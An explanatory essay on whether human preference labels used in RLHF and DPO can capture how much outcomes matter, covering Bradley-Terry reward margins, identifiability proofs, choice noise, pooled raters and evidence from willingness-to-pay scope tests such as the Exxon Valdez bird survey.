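# Whether Human Preference Data Can Encode the Magnitude of Outcomes

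## What a preference label records

Preference data record people's judgments about which of two or more AI outputs is better. Developers use them to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and video games, and later used it to make language models follow instructions.

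A judgment that one answer is better does not show how much better it is. Some mistakes can injure the person who relies on an answer, while others delay a reader by half a second. Whether preference data record this difference matters to anyone who collects the data or has to decide how far to trust a model trained on them.

### One label, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a liquid medicine to give a small child. The model writes two answers that are identical except that one misplaces the decimal point and recommends ten times the right dose. A rater reads both and picks the safe one. The dataset gains one row containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

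In another row of the dataset, the prompt asks for a summary of a novel, and the two answers differ by one misspelled word. The rater picks the one without the error, and the row has the same three fields. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use a similar pair of cases in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* and point out that each improvement is recorded as a single "win".

The format has changed little since *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which asked people to compare short video clips of a simulated robot or a game. Raters could choose the better clip but could not record that it was much better. If they marked two clips as equally good, the researchers credited each with half a win. If they marked them as impossible to compare, the researchers dropped the pair.

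In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, 36 for a ranking of nine answers, and trained on the pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

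The rows train a reward model, often a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects those numbers to choices. Call the score of answer A minus the score of answer B the reward margin, *m*. Then:

P(a rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the margin is 1 and A's predicted chance is 73%; a margin of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons can therefore determine reward differences but never the level of a score. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise warns against reading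 a raw score as an absolute utility. Christiano and colleagues compared the margin to the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings. That gap predicts how often the stronger player wins, but it doesn't depend on what is at stake in the game.

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each row, the penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model currently gives to the rater's choice. If the model starts with a margin of zero on both the medicine pair and the novel pair, the penalty is 0.69 for each, and each row pushes its two scores apart equally strongly.

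In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores. A second penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. In the idealised solution that Liu and colleagues give, training multiplies the odds of the model writing A rather than B by e^(m/τ), where m is the margin by which A outscores B and τ sets the strength of the drift penalty. With τ at 1, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a margin of 3 multiplies them by 20. So although the reward model learns from comparisons, the size of its score margins affects how much the language model changes. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this arrangement to control engineering, the source of the optimisation methods, where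 a reward or cost is something definite, such as the energy a machine uses.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. To do this, it rewrites the difference between the two answers' rewards in terms of the language model's own probabilities. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula, so it still assumes that the probability of choosing one answer over the other depends on that difference.

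Counting every win equally does harm mainly because training can't fix every flaw at once. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a DPO run and found that 27% of them ended with a worse loss than they started with, even as the overall loss fell. Training made the loss worse on some examples while improving it on others, and the data contained no information about which ones mattered more.

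### Size, stakes, strength and choice probability

People use "how much" a preference matters loosely, to mean at least four quantities. *Size* is the countable extent of an outcome, such as the number of children who get the wrong dose, birds killed, or dollars lost. *Stakes* are the difference in value between two outcomes. A misprint in a leaflet that a million people read has a large size and low stakes. Stakes can also grow more slowly than size, as when a second million dollars is worth less to its owner than the first.

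*Preference strength* is how much better a rater says, or seems to think, one option is than another. It can fail to reflect the stakes at all, since a rater who overlooks the decimal point has no strong feelings about an answer that could poison a child. Even an attentive rater sees only text and has to imagine the consequences. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their contractors whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

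*Choice probability* is how often raters pick one option over the other. It is the only one of the four that the Bradley-Terry formula takes from the data.

| | Dosing error | Spelling mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One child, ten times the dose | One reader, one word |
| Stakes | Possible poisoning | A moment's irritation |
| Preference strength, if the rater notices | Very strong | Slight |
| Choice probability, if raters notice | Near 100% | Near 100% |
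| Entry in the dataset | One win | One win |

The formula infers the strength of a preference from the probability of each choice, which is reasonable for close calls. If raters split 55 to 45 on one pair of poems and 80 to 20 on another, the second pair probably does differ more. But the inference fails when nearly all raters agree. Whitfill and Slocum observe that correcting a dangerous medical error and correcting an obvious spelling error would both produce choice frequencies near 100%, so the formula would treat the two corrections as equally important. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however large the difference between the clips they are comparing. This assumption also limits how often an option can win to 95% of the time, however important the choice is.

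The less serious error can even get the larger margin. Anyone can spot a spelling mistake, but only raters who know the correct dose or check it will catch a dosing error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose 98% of raters reject the misspelling and only 80% reject the overdose. Solving the formula for the margin gives 3.9 for the spelling pair and 1.4 for the dosing pair. The reward model would then learn that the spelling matters nearly three times as much as the dose, even though the raters were honest and the calculation was correct.

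Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give a similar case in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Evaluators always recognise actions of type A as worth 1. They recognise actions of type B as worth 10 on 40% of examples, but overlook their value and score them 0 on the other 60%. Type A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons, although evaluators value type B at 4 on average. Choosing by majority in such cases favours the option that is slightly better most of the time, even if it occasionally causes severe harm.

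The discussion so far assumes that the choice probability is known. In real datasets it seldom is because, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, most contain only one comparison, by one rater, for any given pair of answers. The reward model has to estimate from similar pairs how many of a hundred raters would have made the same choice.

Preference labels are *ordinal* data, which give only an order, like the finishing places in a race. *Cardinal* data also give the relative sizes of the differences, like the finishing times. The reward margin is cardinal in one sense, but it measures how consistently people choose. Using it to measure stakes requires assuming that this consistency increases in proportion to what is at stake.

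### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Given all this, asking for a number seems the obvious thing to do. The early researchers had reasons not to.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk seven tasks, including estimating distances between cities, guessing ages from photographs and rating advertising taglines. Each experiment had 100 workers. Some gave a number for each item, and others only said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons to see which group ordered the items better. The workers who compared did better on all seven tasks. For city distances, their error rate was 17%, compared with 46% for those who estimated. Comparing was also faster. The median worker took 144 seconds to compare paragraphs by number of spelling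 mistakes and 525 seconds to count the mistakes.

Shah and colleagues argue that scores can be less informative than direct comparisons, even though anyone can derive a comparison from two scores. People do not compare items by first scoring each one in their heads, so the two tasks draw on different judgments with different amounts of noise. That seems right, but these error rates measure only how well people order items. They don't measure what the scores revealed about how far apart the items were, which is the information one would want from a label meant to convey stakes. The researchers acknowledged that a single comparison yields one bit of information, and they advised trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

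Three years later Christiano and colleagues gave consistency as their main reason for using comparisons: people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. Comparing was also quick, at three to five seconds per judgment. They tested the choice by training on the true scores instead of comparisons, with a computer supplying both. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied so widely in scale that a model had trouble predicting them. In the Atari games they avoided this problem by clipping rewards until little more than the sign remained. They added that clipping would not suit the robot tasks, where the relative magnitude of rewards matters for learning. The difficulty with scale was therefore already known in 2017, and comparisons were attractive partly because they reduced it.

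Later authors make much the same case for comparisons. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write that people find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that scores are more expressive, but list poor calibration, greater mental effort and more inconsistency between raters among their drawbacks. These findings concern particular kinds of score, often a number with no reference point, so other ways of asking may work better.

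Developers now also use the chosen-or-rejected format out of habit and because their software is built for it. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert reports that Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". He adds that almost everyone reduces such ratings to chosen and rejected before training, discarding the strength of each preference, because the standard Bradley-Terry loss uses only those two labels.

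### Whether people respond to size at all

A better format helps only if raters' judgments vary with how much is at stake. The longest record on this question comes from economics, where researchers have run contingent valuation surveys since well before RLHF. These surveys measure willingness to pay (WTP) by asking what people would pay for something with no market price, such as a cleaner river or the survival of a species. If people attend to size, they should offer more for a larger benefit. Critics, some of them funded by the oil company Exxon, argued that respondents often don't, and their best-known example was a survey about saving birds. Carson, in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, disputes that such insensitivity is general. The dispute matters for preference data because raters of AI answers, much like survey respondents, read a description of an outcome and judge its worth without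 experiencing it. Whitfill and Slocum propose replacing plain comparisons with WTP questions.

Preference data could fail to encode the magnitude of outcomes for two separate reasons. First, choices between pairs may not reveal how much each choice matters, however many are collected. Whitfill and Slocum prove that ordinal data alone cannot always identify the best model, and *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) argues that the ordinal format remains a limit even when developers collect comparisons continuously and at scale. Second, people's judgments may not reflect how much the outcomes matter. If a rater would pay the same to prevent one poisoning as to prevent a thousand, asking for a dollar amount instead of a choice will produce a more detailed label that still lacks this information.

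## What pairwise choices can identify

Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of a certain kind would determine its value. When a quantity is not identified, different values can produce the same data, and no analysis can tell them apart. Whitfill and Slocum prove that pairwise comparisons do not identify what a developer needs to know to choose between whole models, each of which answers many prompts.

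### Two people with identical data

In this setup, a language model is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Training can reach only some of these rules, called the feasible models, because a network has a limited number of weights and developers keep it close to its starting point. The developer's preferences among models imply a ranking of the answers to each prompt, since two models can differ only in how they answer that prompt. A dataset of comparisons records this ranking pair by pair. The theorem is that no algorithm that uses only such data, however many comparisons it contains, can find the developer's favourite feasible model for every set of preferences the developer might have.

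For the proof, suppose only two models are feasible. The first gives the parent the right dose of medicine but leaves a misspelling in the summary of the novel. The second corrects the spelling but misplaces the decimal point in the dose. Ana and Ben both prefer the right dose to the wrong one and the correct spelling to the misspelling, and they agree about every other pair of answers too. Ana has small children and cares more about the dose, so she wants the first model. Ben edits a literary magazine and will never ask about medicine, so he wants the second. If they label the same pairs, their datasets will be identical, and an algorithm will return the same model for both, so one of them will get the wrong model. Labelling more pairs wouldn't help, because they would agree on those too.

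In the theorem, Ana and Ben represent two sets of priorities that a single developer might have, rather than two people whose dispute needs settling. The rows are the same under both sets.

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the difference with an example of two models compared on three prompts. The first model fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while the second does better on the other two by 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but its gains total only 0.4, and it would need 500 such wins to equal the value of fixing the medical error.

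The theorem matters only where training has to make one answer worse to improve another. If a third feasible model got both the dose and the spelling right, comparisons would be enough to find it. But Whitfill and Slocum's DPO run improved some examples and made others worse, which suggests that such tradeoffs are common. The theorem also concerns only guarantees, so an algorithm can still pick the right model by luck or because the important prompts happen to have more rows.

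Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, because any change to the scores that preserves the order leads to the same choice of answer. This is true when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of 500 answers to one prompt, as they did in their tests, but not when improving one answer makes another worse or when outcomes are uncertain. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, describe a choice between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the risky action goes well nine times in ten. If the good, mediocre and catastrophic outcomes score 3, 2 and 1, the risky action averages 2.8 and beats the safe one. If the catastrophe scores −100 instead, the outcomes keep the same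 order, but the risky action averages −7.3 and the safe one is better.

### Scores in units of choice noise

One reply to the theorem is that real raters waver, unlike Ana and Ben, who always pick the answer they like better. Raters presumably waver more when two answers are nearly equal in value. If so, the share of choices that go each way depends on the size of the difference in value, and the Bradley-Terry formula can recover that difference from the share.

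To see what the formula recovers, suppose that a rater perceives the value of each answer with some random error. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers, and let *q* be the typical size of the error, or the choice noise. In the version that Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) use in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, *q* can vary from prompt to prompt, and the probability that the rater picks the better answer is:

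P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/q))

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the standard Bradley-Terry formula is the special case in which the choice noise *q* is 1 everywhere. The reward margin therefore estimates Δ/*q*, the difference in value measured in units of that noise.

Suppose raters spot the misspelling and the dosing error 99% of the time each. Both pairs then get a gap of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. If the misspelling lowers value by 0.2 units, the noise on that pair must be about 0.04. If the dosing error lowers value by 100 units, the noise must be about 22. Raters would therefore make the same choices if the dosing error mattered 500 times as much and judgments about it were 500 times as noisy as they would if the two errors mattered equally and judgments about them were equally noisy.

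The reply assumes that noise is the same on every prompt. There is good evidence that it isn't, though a 500-fold difference sounds extreme. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) examines why people contradict themselves when they face the same choice twice. In its model, consistency depends on the difference in value divided by how dissimilar the options are, and people are most consistent when the choice involves no trade-off.

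One of the paper's illustrations uses phone plans. The $11 plan charges $3.45 per gigabyte, the $32 plan $1.60 and the $10.95 plan $4.45. A customer who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month would pay about $50 on either the $11 plan or the $32 plan and about $61 on the $10.95 plan, so choosing either of the first two over the third saves about $11 a month. The $11 plan is easy to recognize as better than the $10.95 plan, because its monthly fee is only five cents higher and it charges a dollar less per gigabyte, but recognizing that the $32 plan is also better takes some arithmetic.

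Shubatt and Yang tested the idea on large sets of choices between goods, lotteries and delayed payments. People were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves when the trade-offs were hardest than when they were easiest. Similar values of the options and differences between people could not fully explain this gap.

The same thing could easily happen with AI answers. A rater faces no trade-off between two summaries that differ only by one misspelled word. But an answer with the wrong dose will often differ from the alternative in other ways too, perhaps by being warmer or better organised, and the rater has to weigh those qualities against the error. Choices about the dose would then be noisier and the margin smaller, for reasons unrelated to what happens to the child.

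Whitfill and Slocum also tested the reply on data, by asking raters what they would pay for the better answer. Reward differences learned from plain choices predicted these amounts badly, and training on the amounts themselves cut the squared error by 56%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model trained on dollar amounts has an advantage in predicting them. They add that the amounts do not follow the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry formula, but the formula assumes that curve only for the errors within a single comparison, not for how values are spread across different pairs.

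### When nearly everyone agrees

Even if the noise were the same everywhere, choice frequencies would measure large differences poorly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a rater picks the less valuable answer is 1/(1 + e^m), where *m* is the gap in value, and this chance shrinks very quickly as *m* grows.

| Gap | Reversals expected in 1,000 repeats | Repeats needed to expect one reversal |
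|---|---|---|
| 1 | 269 | 4 |
| 3 | 47 | 21 |
| 5 | 7 | 149 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 22,000 |

A team that collected 1,000 judgments of one pair would see about seven reversals if the gap were 5, and almost certainly none if it were 10 or 20. If it saw none, the team could be 95% confident that the gap was above 5.8 but could not put an upper limit on it.

Most datasets hold only one judgment per pair. If each answer appears in only one pair, *N* answers yield *N*/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues note that estimating a separate score for every answer would take a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as *N* log *N*. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, which had 1.7 million comparisons of only 130 models. If a pair with one comparison is fitted alone, the best-fitting gap between its two scores is infinite, because the training penalty keeps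 falling as the gap widens. The gap a reward model ends up with depends on when training stops and on what the model has learned from other pairs.

Sun and colleagues also show that a small error in the estimated probability P produces an error in the reward gap that is 1/(P(1 − P)) times as large. This factor is 4 when raters split evenly, about 150 at a gap of 5, and about 22,000 at a gap of 10. They conclude that raters should compare answers that are fairly close in reward.

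Their advice suggests a partial way around the problem. Suppose a developer can find four intermediate answers that divide a gap of 10 into five steps of 2. Raters would reverse about 12% of their choices at each step, and 200 judgments per step would be enough to estimate the whole gap to within about 1. The same 1,000 judgments comparing only the two extreme answers would probably produce no reversals. The steps add up correctly only if the noise is the same at every step, and the total is still in units of noise.

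*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that combining score gaps to predict an unobserved preference is unreliable when the gaps are large. Suppose raters prefer A to B 99% of the time and C to B 98% of the time, and nobody has compared A with C. Two reward models trained on these data might learn slightly different probabilities for A against B, say 99.99% and 98.01%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these correspond to score gaps of 9.2 and 3.9. Since C's gap over B is also 3.9, one model predicts that raters will choose A over C 99.5% of the time, while the other predicts an even split. (The paper prints 96% where its equation gives 99.5%.) A difference of two percentage points between the models on A against B therefore leads to a difference of nearly fifty on A against C.

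They tested whether this happens in a language model by using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on invented preferences about animals. In one kind of dataset, dogs were preferred in 99% of the rows comparing dogs with birds, and birds were preferred in between 0 and 100% of the rows comparing birds with cats. No rows compared dogs with cats. They then asked each trained model 200 times which animal it preferred. Comparatively small changes in the data could move a learned preference from near 0 to near 100%. Some jumps did not occur where the theory predicted, and they suspect this was due to the model's existing biases and difficulties in training.

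Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept some instability to represent near-certain preferences, or soften those preferences to gain stability. This tradeoff makes it awkward to represent high stakes, since a possibly fatal error is a case where one would want a near-certain preference. They also prove that models of rankings of three or more options are less sensitive than models of pairs, although rankings cost more to collect. Later researchers have tried to measure strength of preference without relying on probabilities close to 100%. Kaufmann and colleagues rank the comparisons themselves by outside signs of how strong each preference is, and Khorasani and colleagues combine raters' stated strength of preference with an estimate of the noise on each prompt.

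### Which constants stay free

No method can recover scores completely, and a developer doesn't need it to. Whitfill and Slocum work out how much can safely remain unknown. If the developer's preferences among models satisfy four standard axioms of decision theory (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then there are scores for individual answers such that the developer always prefers the model with the higher expected score, summed over prompts. Two sets of scores, *r* and *r′*, rank all models identically exactly when

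r′(prompt, answer) = a × r(prompt, answer) + b(prompt)

where *a* is a positive number shared by all prompts and *b* can be different for each one.

The free constant for each prompt doesn't affect how the models rank. Adding 50 to the score of every answer to the medicine prompt raises every model's total by 50, because every model has to answer it. But multiplying the scores on that prompt alone can change the ranking. If the dosing gap grows 500-fold and the spelling gap stays the same, Ben's favourite model can lose to Ana's.

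Choice frequencies can't identify the multiplier on each prompt's values. Khorasani and colleagues point out that if the values and the noise on one prompt grow by the same factor, every choice probability on that prompt stays the same. A developer doesn't need to know the offset for each prompt or a single multiplier shared by the whole dataset, but choices also leave a separate multiplier unknown for each prompt.

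The reply from choice frequencies therefore works if four conditions hold:

1. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the noise is the same on every prompt or differs by known amounts.
2. There are enough choices to estimate each gap, if necessary by way of intermediate answers.
3. The choices come from one person, or from people who value the answers alike.
4. The values behind the choices match the stakes, which means that raters notice the dosing error and understand what it could do.

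Under these conditions, the scores equal the stakes up to one common multiplier and one offset per prompt, and a developer needs nothing more precise. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) similarly argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that if one person repeated each comparison many times, the Bradley-Terry formula would recover that person's utilities up to a constant.

If the noise differs between prompts by unknown amounts, collecting more choices of the same kind can't satisfy the first condition. Developers have to tie the scale to a known quantity, for example by including a common measure such as money in the comparisons, or by training on willingness to pay instead.

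Khorasani and colleagues examine whether graded labels can identify the magnitude of rewards. In their model, each grade corresponds to a known amount of reward *g*, and each comparison has an underlying score of (Δ − *g*)/*q*, where Δ is the difference in reward between the two answers and *q* is the noise level. For three answers to one prompt, the labels might favor A over B, B over C, and A over C, with every grade worth 1. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the unknown rewards and leaves −1/*q*, which reveals the noise level.

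Now suppose that the grade for A over C is worth 2. Because the grades then add up exactly, the same sum is zero, and *q*, and therefore the scale, stays unknown. The result also assumes that the underlying scores are known, but real labels do not supply them. A single pair of answers can never reveal *q*, and most prompts in the data that Khorasani and colleagues used have only one pair.

### What similar answers can add

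A reward model represents texts as lists of numbers and gives similar scores to texts with similar numbers. Judgments of ten thousand different dosing errors, one for each, can therefore provide some of the information that ten thousand judgments of the same error would. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward varies smoothly enough with these numbers, a neural network trained on enough comparisons can learn the choice probabilities and, for most pairs, the reward differences. Knowing how strong preferences are can also help predict choices that no one was asked to make. In an example from Kaufmann and colleagues, if people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, one can infer that they prefer B to C.

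Pooling of this kind can make up for the lack of repeated judgments, but it doesn't correct for unequal noise. If raters in the pooled data catch 99% of dosing errors and 99% of misspellings, a reward model that learns both percentages accurately will still give both types of error a gap of 4.6.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested pooling with some information about preference strength added. They used MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair of answers, and trained a reward model to give larger reward gaps to pairs on which more of the four agreed. It scored 3.0 percentage points higher than a standard Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models favour better answers. It also matched the standard model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. This is good evidence that information about strength helps a model rank unfamiliar answers. But agreement among four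 raters is also a choice frequency, so it has the same units.

One could also try to learn the noise by pooling. Khorasani and colleagues train a small network to predict a prompt's noise from its features. They keep the network's output between 0.5 and 2, so the predicted noise on one prompt can be at most four times that on another, far short of the factor of 500 in the medicine example. They also warn that the fitted scale may reflect errors in the models used to estimate it and need not match the raters' noise.

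Comparing answers to *different* prompts might reveal more about magnitude. If raters placed the right dose above both summaries of the novel and the wrong dose below both, the gap between the doses would have to be larger than the gap between the summaries. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem does not cover such data because it assumes that both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues found that comparisons across prompts produced better reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. But their annotators were other reward models, which score every answer on a single scale. A person might find it hard to decide whether advice about medicine is better than a summary of a novel.

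### When many people's choices are pooled

So far, all the choices have come from one set of values. Real datasets mix the choices of many people, and the intensity of a minority's preferences can disappear in the mixture.

Suppose a cooking assistant can either warn that a sauce contains peanuts or leave the warning out. For the 2.5% of users who have an allergy, the answer with the warning is worth 1 and the answer without it is worth 0. The other 97.5% find the warning slightly tedious, so for them the shorter answer is worth 0.01 and the one with the warning is worth 0. Suppose also that each user chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model in which a value difference of 1 gives log-odds of 5 for the better answer. Users with an allergy then choose the warning 99.3% of the time, and everyone else chooses the shorter answer 51.2% of the time. Overall, the choices split almost exactly evenly,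 even though the average value of the warning across all users is more than 2.5 times that of the shorter answer.

Choice probabilities saturate because they can't go above 100%, so pairwise choices can understate strong preferences. A user with an allergy cares 100 times as much as a user without one, but their choices are 49 percentage points away from an even split, compared with 1.25 points for other users. Each user with an allergy therefore counts for about 40 others instead of 100.

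Gölz and colleagues use a population like this to prove a general limit. They add many more answers that the majority finds slightly useful and the minority finds useless. Every pair of answers then splits evenly, and no method can find the valuable one except by guessing. They call the resulting loss *distortion*, the best average utility that any permitted model could achieve divided by the average utility of the model that training produces, in the worst case. If each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

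(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

where β is the gap produced by the largest possible difference in value. At β = 5, as in the peanut example, this is about 2.5, so even the best method can end up with 40% of the achievable average. For large β it is close to β/2.

RLHF and DPO can produce more distortion than the data make unavoidable. Without a limit on how far training may move the model, their worst-case distortion is at least about β for large β and grows no faster than β². With a limit, it can grow exponentially in β, and it is unbounded for some ways of choosing which answers to pair. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a model whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other permitted model. It achieves the lowest distortion the data allow, with or without the limit. Some of the loss under RLHF therefore comes from fitting a single set of scores to people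 who disagree, and a different algorithm can avoid it. These worst-case results don't show how much a typical chatbot loses.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that when users have different preferences, DPO with unlimited data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting score that here measures how often an answer beats the other answers in the dataset. In one example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries (worth 4 to them, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), a third have the opposite preferences, and a third slightly prefer medium summaries (1 against 0 for the others). Medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative, so DPO ranks them first, even though long and short summaries both have a higher average value.

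The Borda count also depends on which answers the developer included. In another example, raising one answer's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% is enough to reverse DPO's ranking of two other answers. Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, using scores they had estimated for groups of respondents. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking in 20% of the questions.

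They prove that nobody can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices, but a little information about the raters helps. A developer who knows which pairs of labels came from the same person can apply an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of user labels every pair, training can recover the average reward. With more than three types, however, any DPO-style method that does so has to discard the pairs on which the types disagree. In a test with three simulated types who preferred different lengths, such a method raised a DPO-trained model's agreement with the true average from 67.4% to 71.7%.

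Longer rankings also help. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices cannot identify how preferences are distributed among raters. That requires rankings of at least three answers, like those the InstructGPT contractors gave. Repeated choices by the same person are harder to obtain. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) reports that 90,000 users cast the 240,000 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset from January 2024, fewer than three each on average.

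## Testing whether people respond to size: evidence from willingness-to-pay surveys

Pairwise choices don't show how much is at stake in each prompt. Raters could also be asked how much they would pay for the better answer, but this helps only if they would pay more when more is at stake. Economists have argued for four decades about whether people do, mostly over surveys about pollution and wildlife, because courts and governments wanted to know whether the answers could be used to set the damages a polluter owes.

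### How a scope test works

In a scope test, researchers describe a benefit, such as a programme that keeps birds from drowning in oil, and a way of paying for it. They write a second version that changes only the size of the benefit, then compare what people say they would pay under each. The survey passes if the stated payments for the larger benefit are higher by more than chance would explain.

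Researchers can give each version to a separate group or have every respondent value both. Carson, who defends contingent valuation, reports that tests of the second kind almost always find a response to size. Critics reply that someone who has just priced a small programme will name a higher figure for a bigger one simply to be consistent. Carson answers with a survey about Mono Lake in California. Respondents valued the first two rises in the water level highly but the third much less, because it would topple many of the lake's famous mineral towers, so they were evidently reading the details. Still, tests with separate groups are closer to most raters' situation, because someone who judges an error that would harm one patient doesn't usually see the same error harming a thousand.

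Scope tests also differ in what they enlarge. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) distinguishes *quantity designs*, which vary the amount of one kind of thing, such as the number of birds, from *list designs*, which add things of other kinds. One list-design survey asked some people about two obscure fish species that DDT had harmed in Los Angeles Harbor, and others about the same fish plus bald eagles and peregrine falcons. The second group offered more. Kahneman and colleagues object that the result would look the same if people cared more about eagles than about fish and ignored the number of species.

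An *embedding design* measures the value of the same good in two ways. One group prices it directly, while another prices a broader category and then says how much of that total should go to the good. In a telephone survey by Kahneman and Jack Knetsch, whose figures Carson reproduces, the 74 people asked directly about better rescue equipment and personnel offered $123 on average. Another 66 offered $136 for environmental services as a whole and assigned only $14 of it to rescue equipment and personnel. Kahneman and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which people offered $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when they considered it alone, and $0.29 when they allocated it a share of a total for environmental programmes.

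These embedding results don't show that people ignore size, because the good being valued stays the same. Carson argues that economic theory predicts such a drop, since someone who has already paid for many programmes has less money left and may have less need of one more. A nearly 300-fold drop seems large for these effects to explain. The drop also suggests a risk in having raters divide a fixed number of points among the errors in an answer, because the points an error gets may depend on how broad a category the raters started from.

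### The bird study

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 led to the best-known scope test. Government claims for damages were likely to include *nonuse values*, meaning what the Alaskan coast was worth to people who would never go there, and only surveys could measure those. Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to study how accurate such surveys were. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports two experiments, one on birds and one on oil spills.

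The bird questionnaire described migratory waterfowl that die in waste-oil ponds in the southwestern United States. A proposed regulation would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. Respondents wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year. The netting would save about 2,000 birds a year in the first version, 20,000 in the second and 200,000 in the third.

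In May and June 1991, recruiters stopped shoppers in two Atlanta-area malls and collected 398, 408 and 399 questionnaires for the three versions. The researchers discarded 29% of the answers, which left 288, 286 and 281. Most of the discarded answers gave no number, or gave a zero that the respondent explained as a protest, for instance because oil companies ought to pay. A few were implausibly large.

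The mean payments were $80, $78 and $88. The median was $25 in all three groups.

Two tests compared the full distributions of answers, and neither found a difference. The answers varied widely, with standard deviations between $132 and $187, so chance could have hidden a moderate increase. In a rough calculation from these figures, the 95% range for the true mean in the 200,000-bird group runs from 22% below to 56% above the mean in the 2,000-bird group. Even a 56% increase would be a very weak response to a hundredfold increase in the number of birds.

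Exxon's involvement in the work is a fair reason to examine the design closely. In the 2010 edition, team member Kevin Boyle writes that the researchers chose their topics "without any pressure or guidance from Exxon". In the same volume, Desvousges recalls that Exxon had circulated a list of research ideas, and he thanks its staff for guidance and comments on all aspects of the work. He also says he expected the survey to pass.

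The design had problems. Carson points out that shoppers filled in the questionnaire themselves, which doesn't encourage close attention, and that many of them were young. The questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million birds on the migration route: "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent", so anyone who went by the percentages saw three small numbers. A few very large answers also skewed the means. When Carson ran a regression on the researchers' trimmed data, which left out the highest and lowest 10%, payments did rise significantly with the share of birds saved, by about $8.50 per percentage point.

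In that reanalysis, the predicted payment rises only from about $48 for 2,000 birds to roughly $65 for 200,000, so it is weaker evidence that people respond to size than it seems. Carson concedes that anyone willing to accept evidence from a quick mall survey should probably count this one as scope insensitivity.

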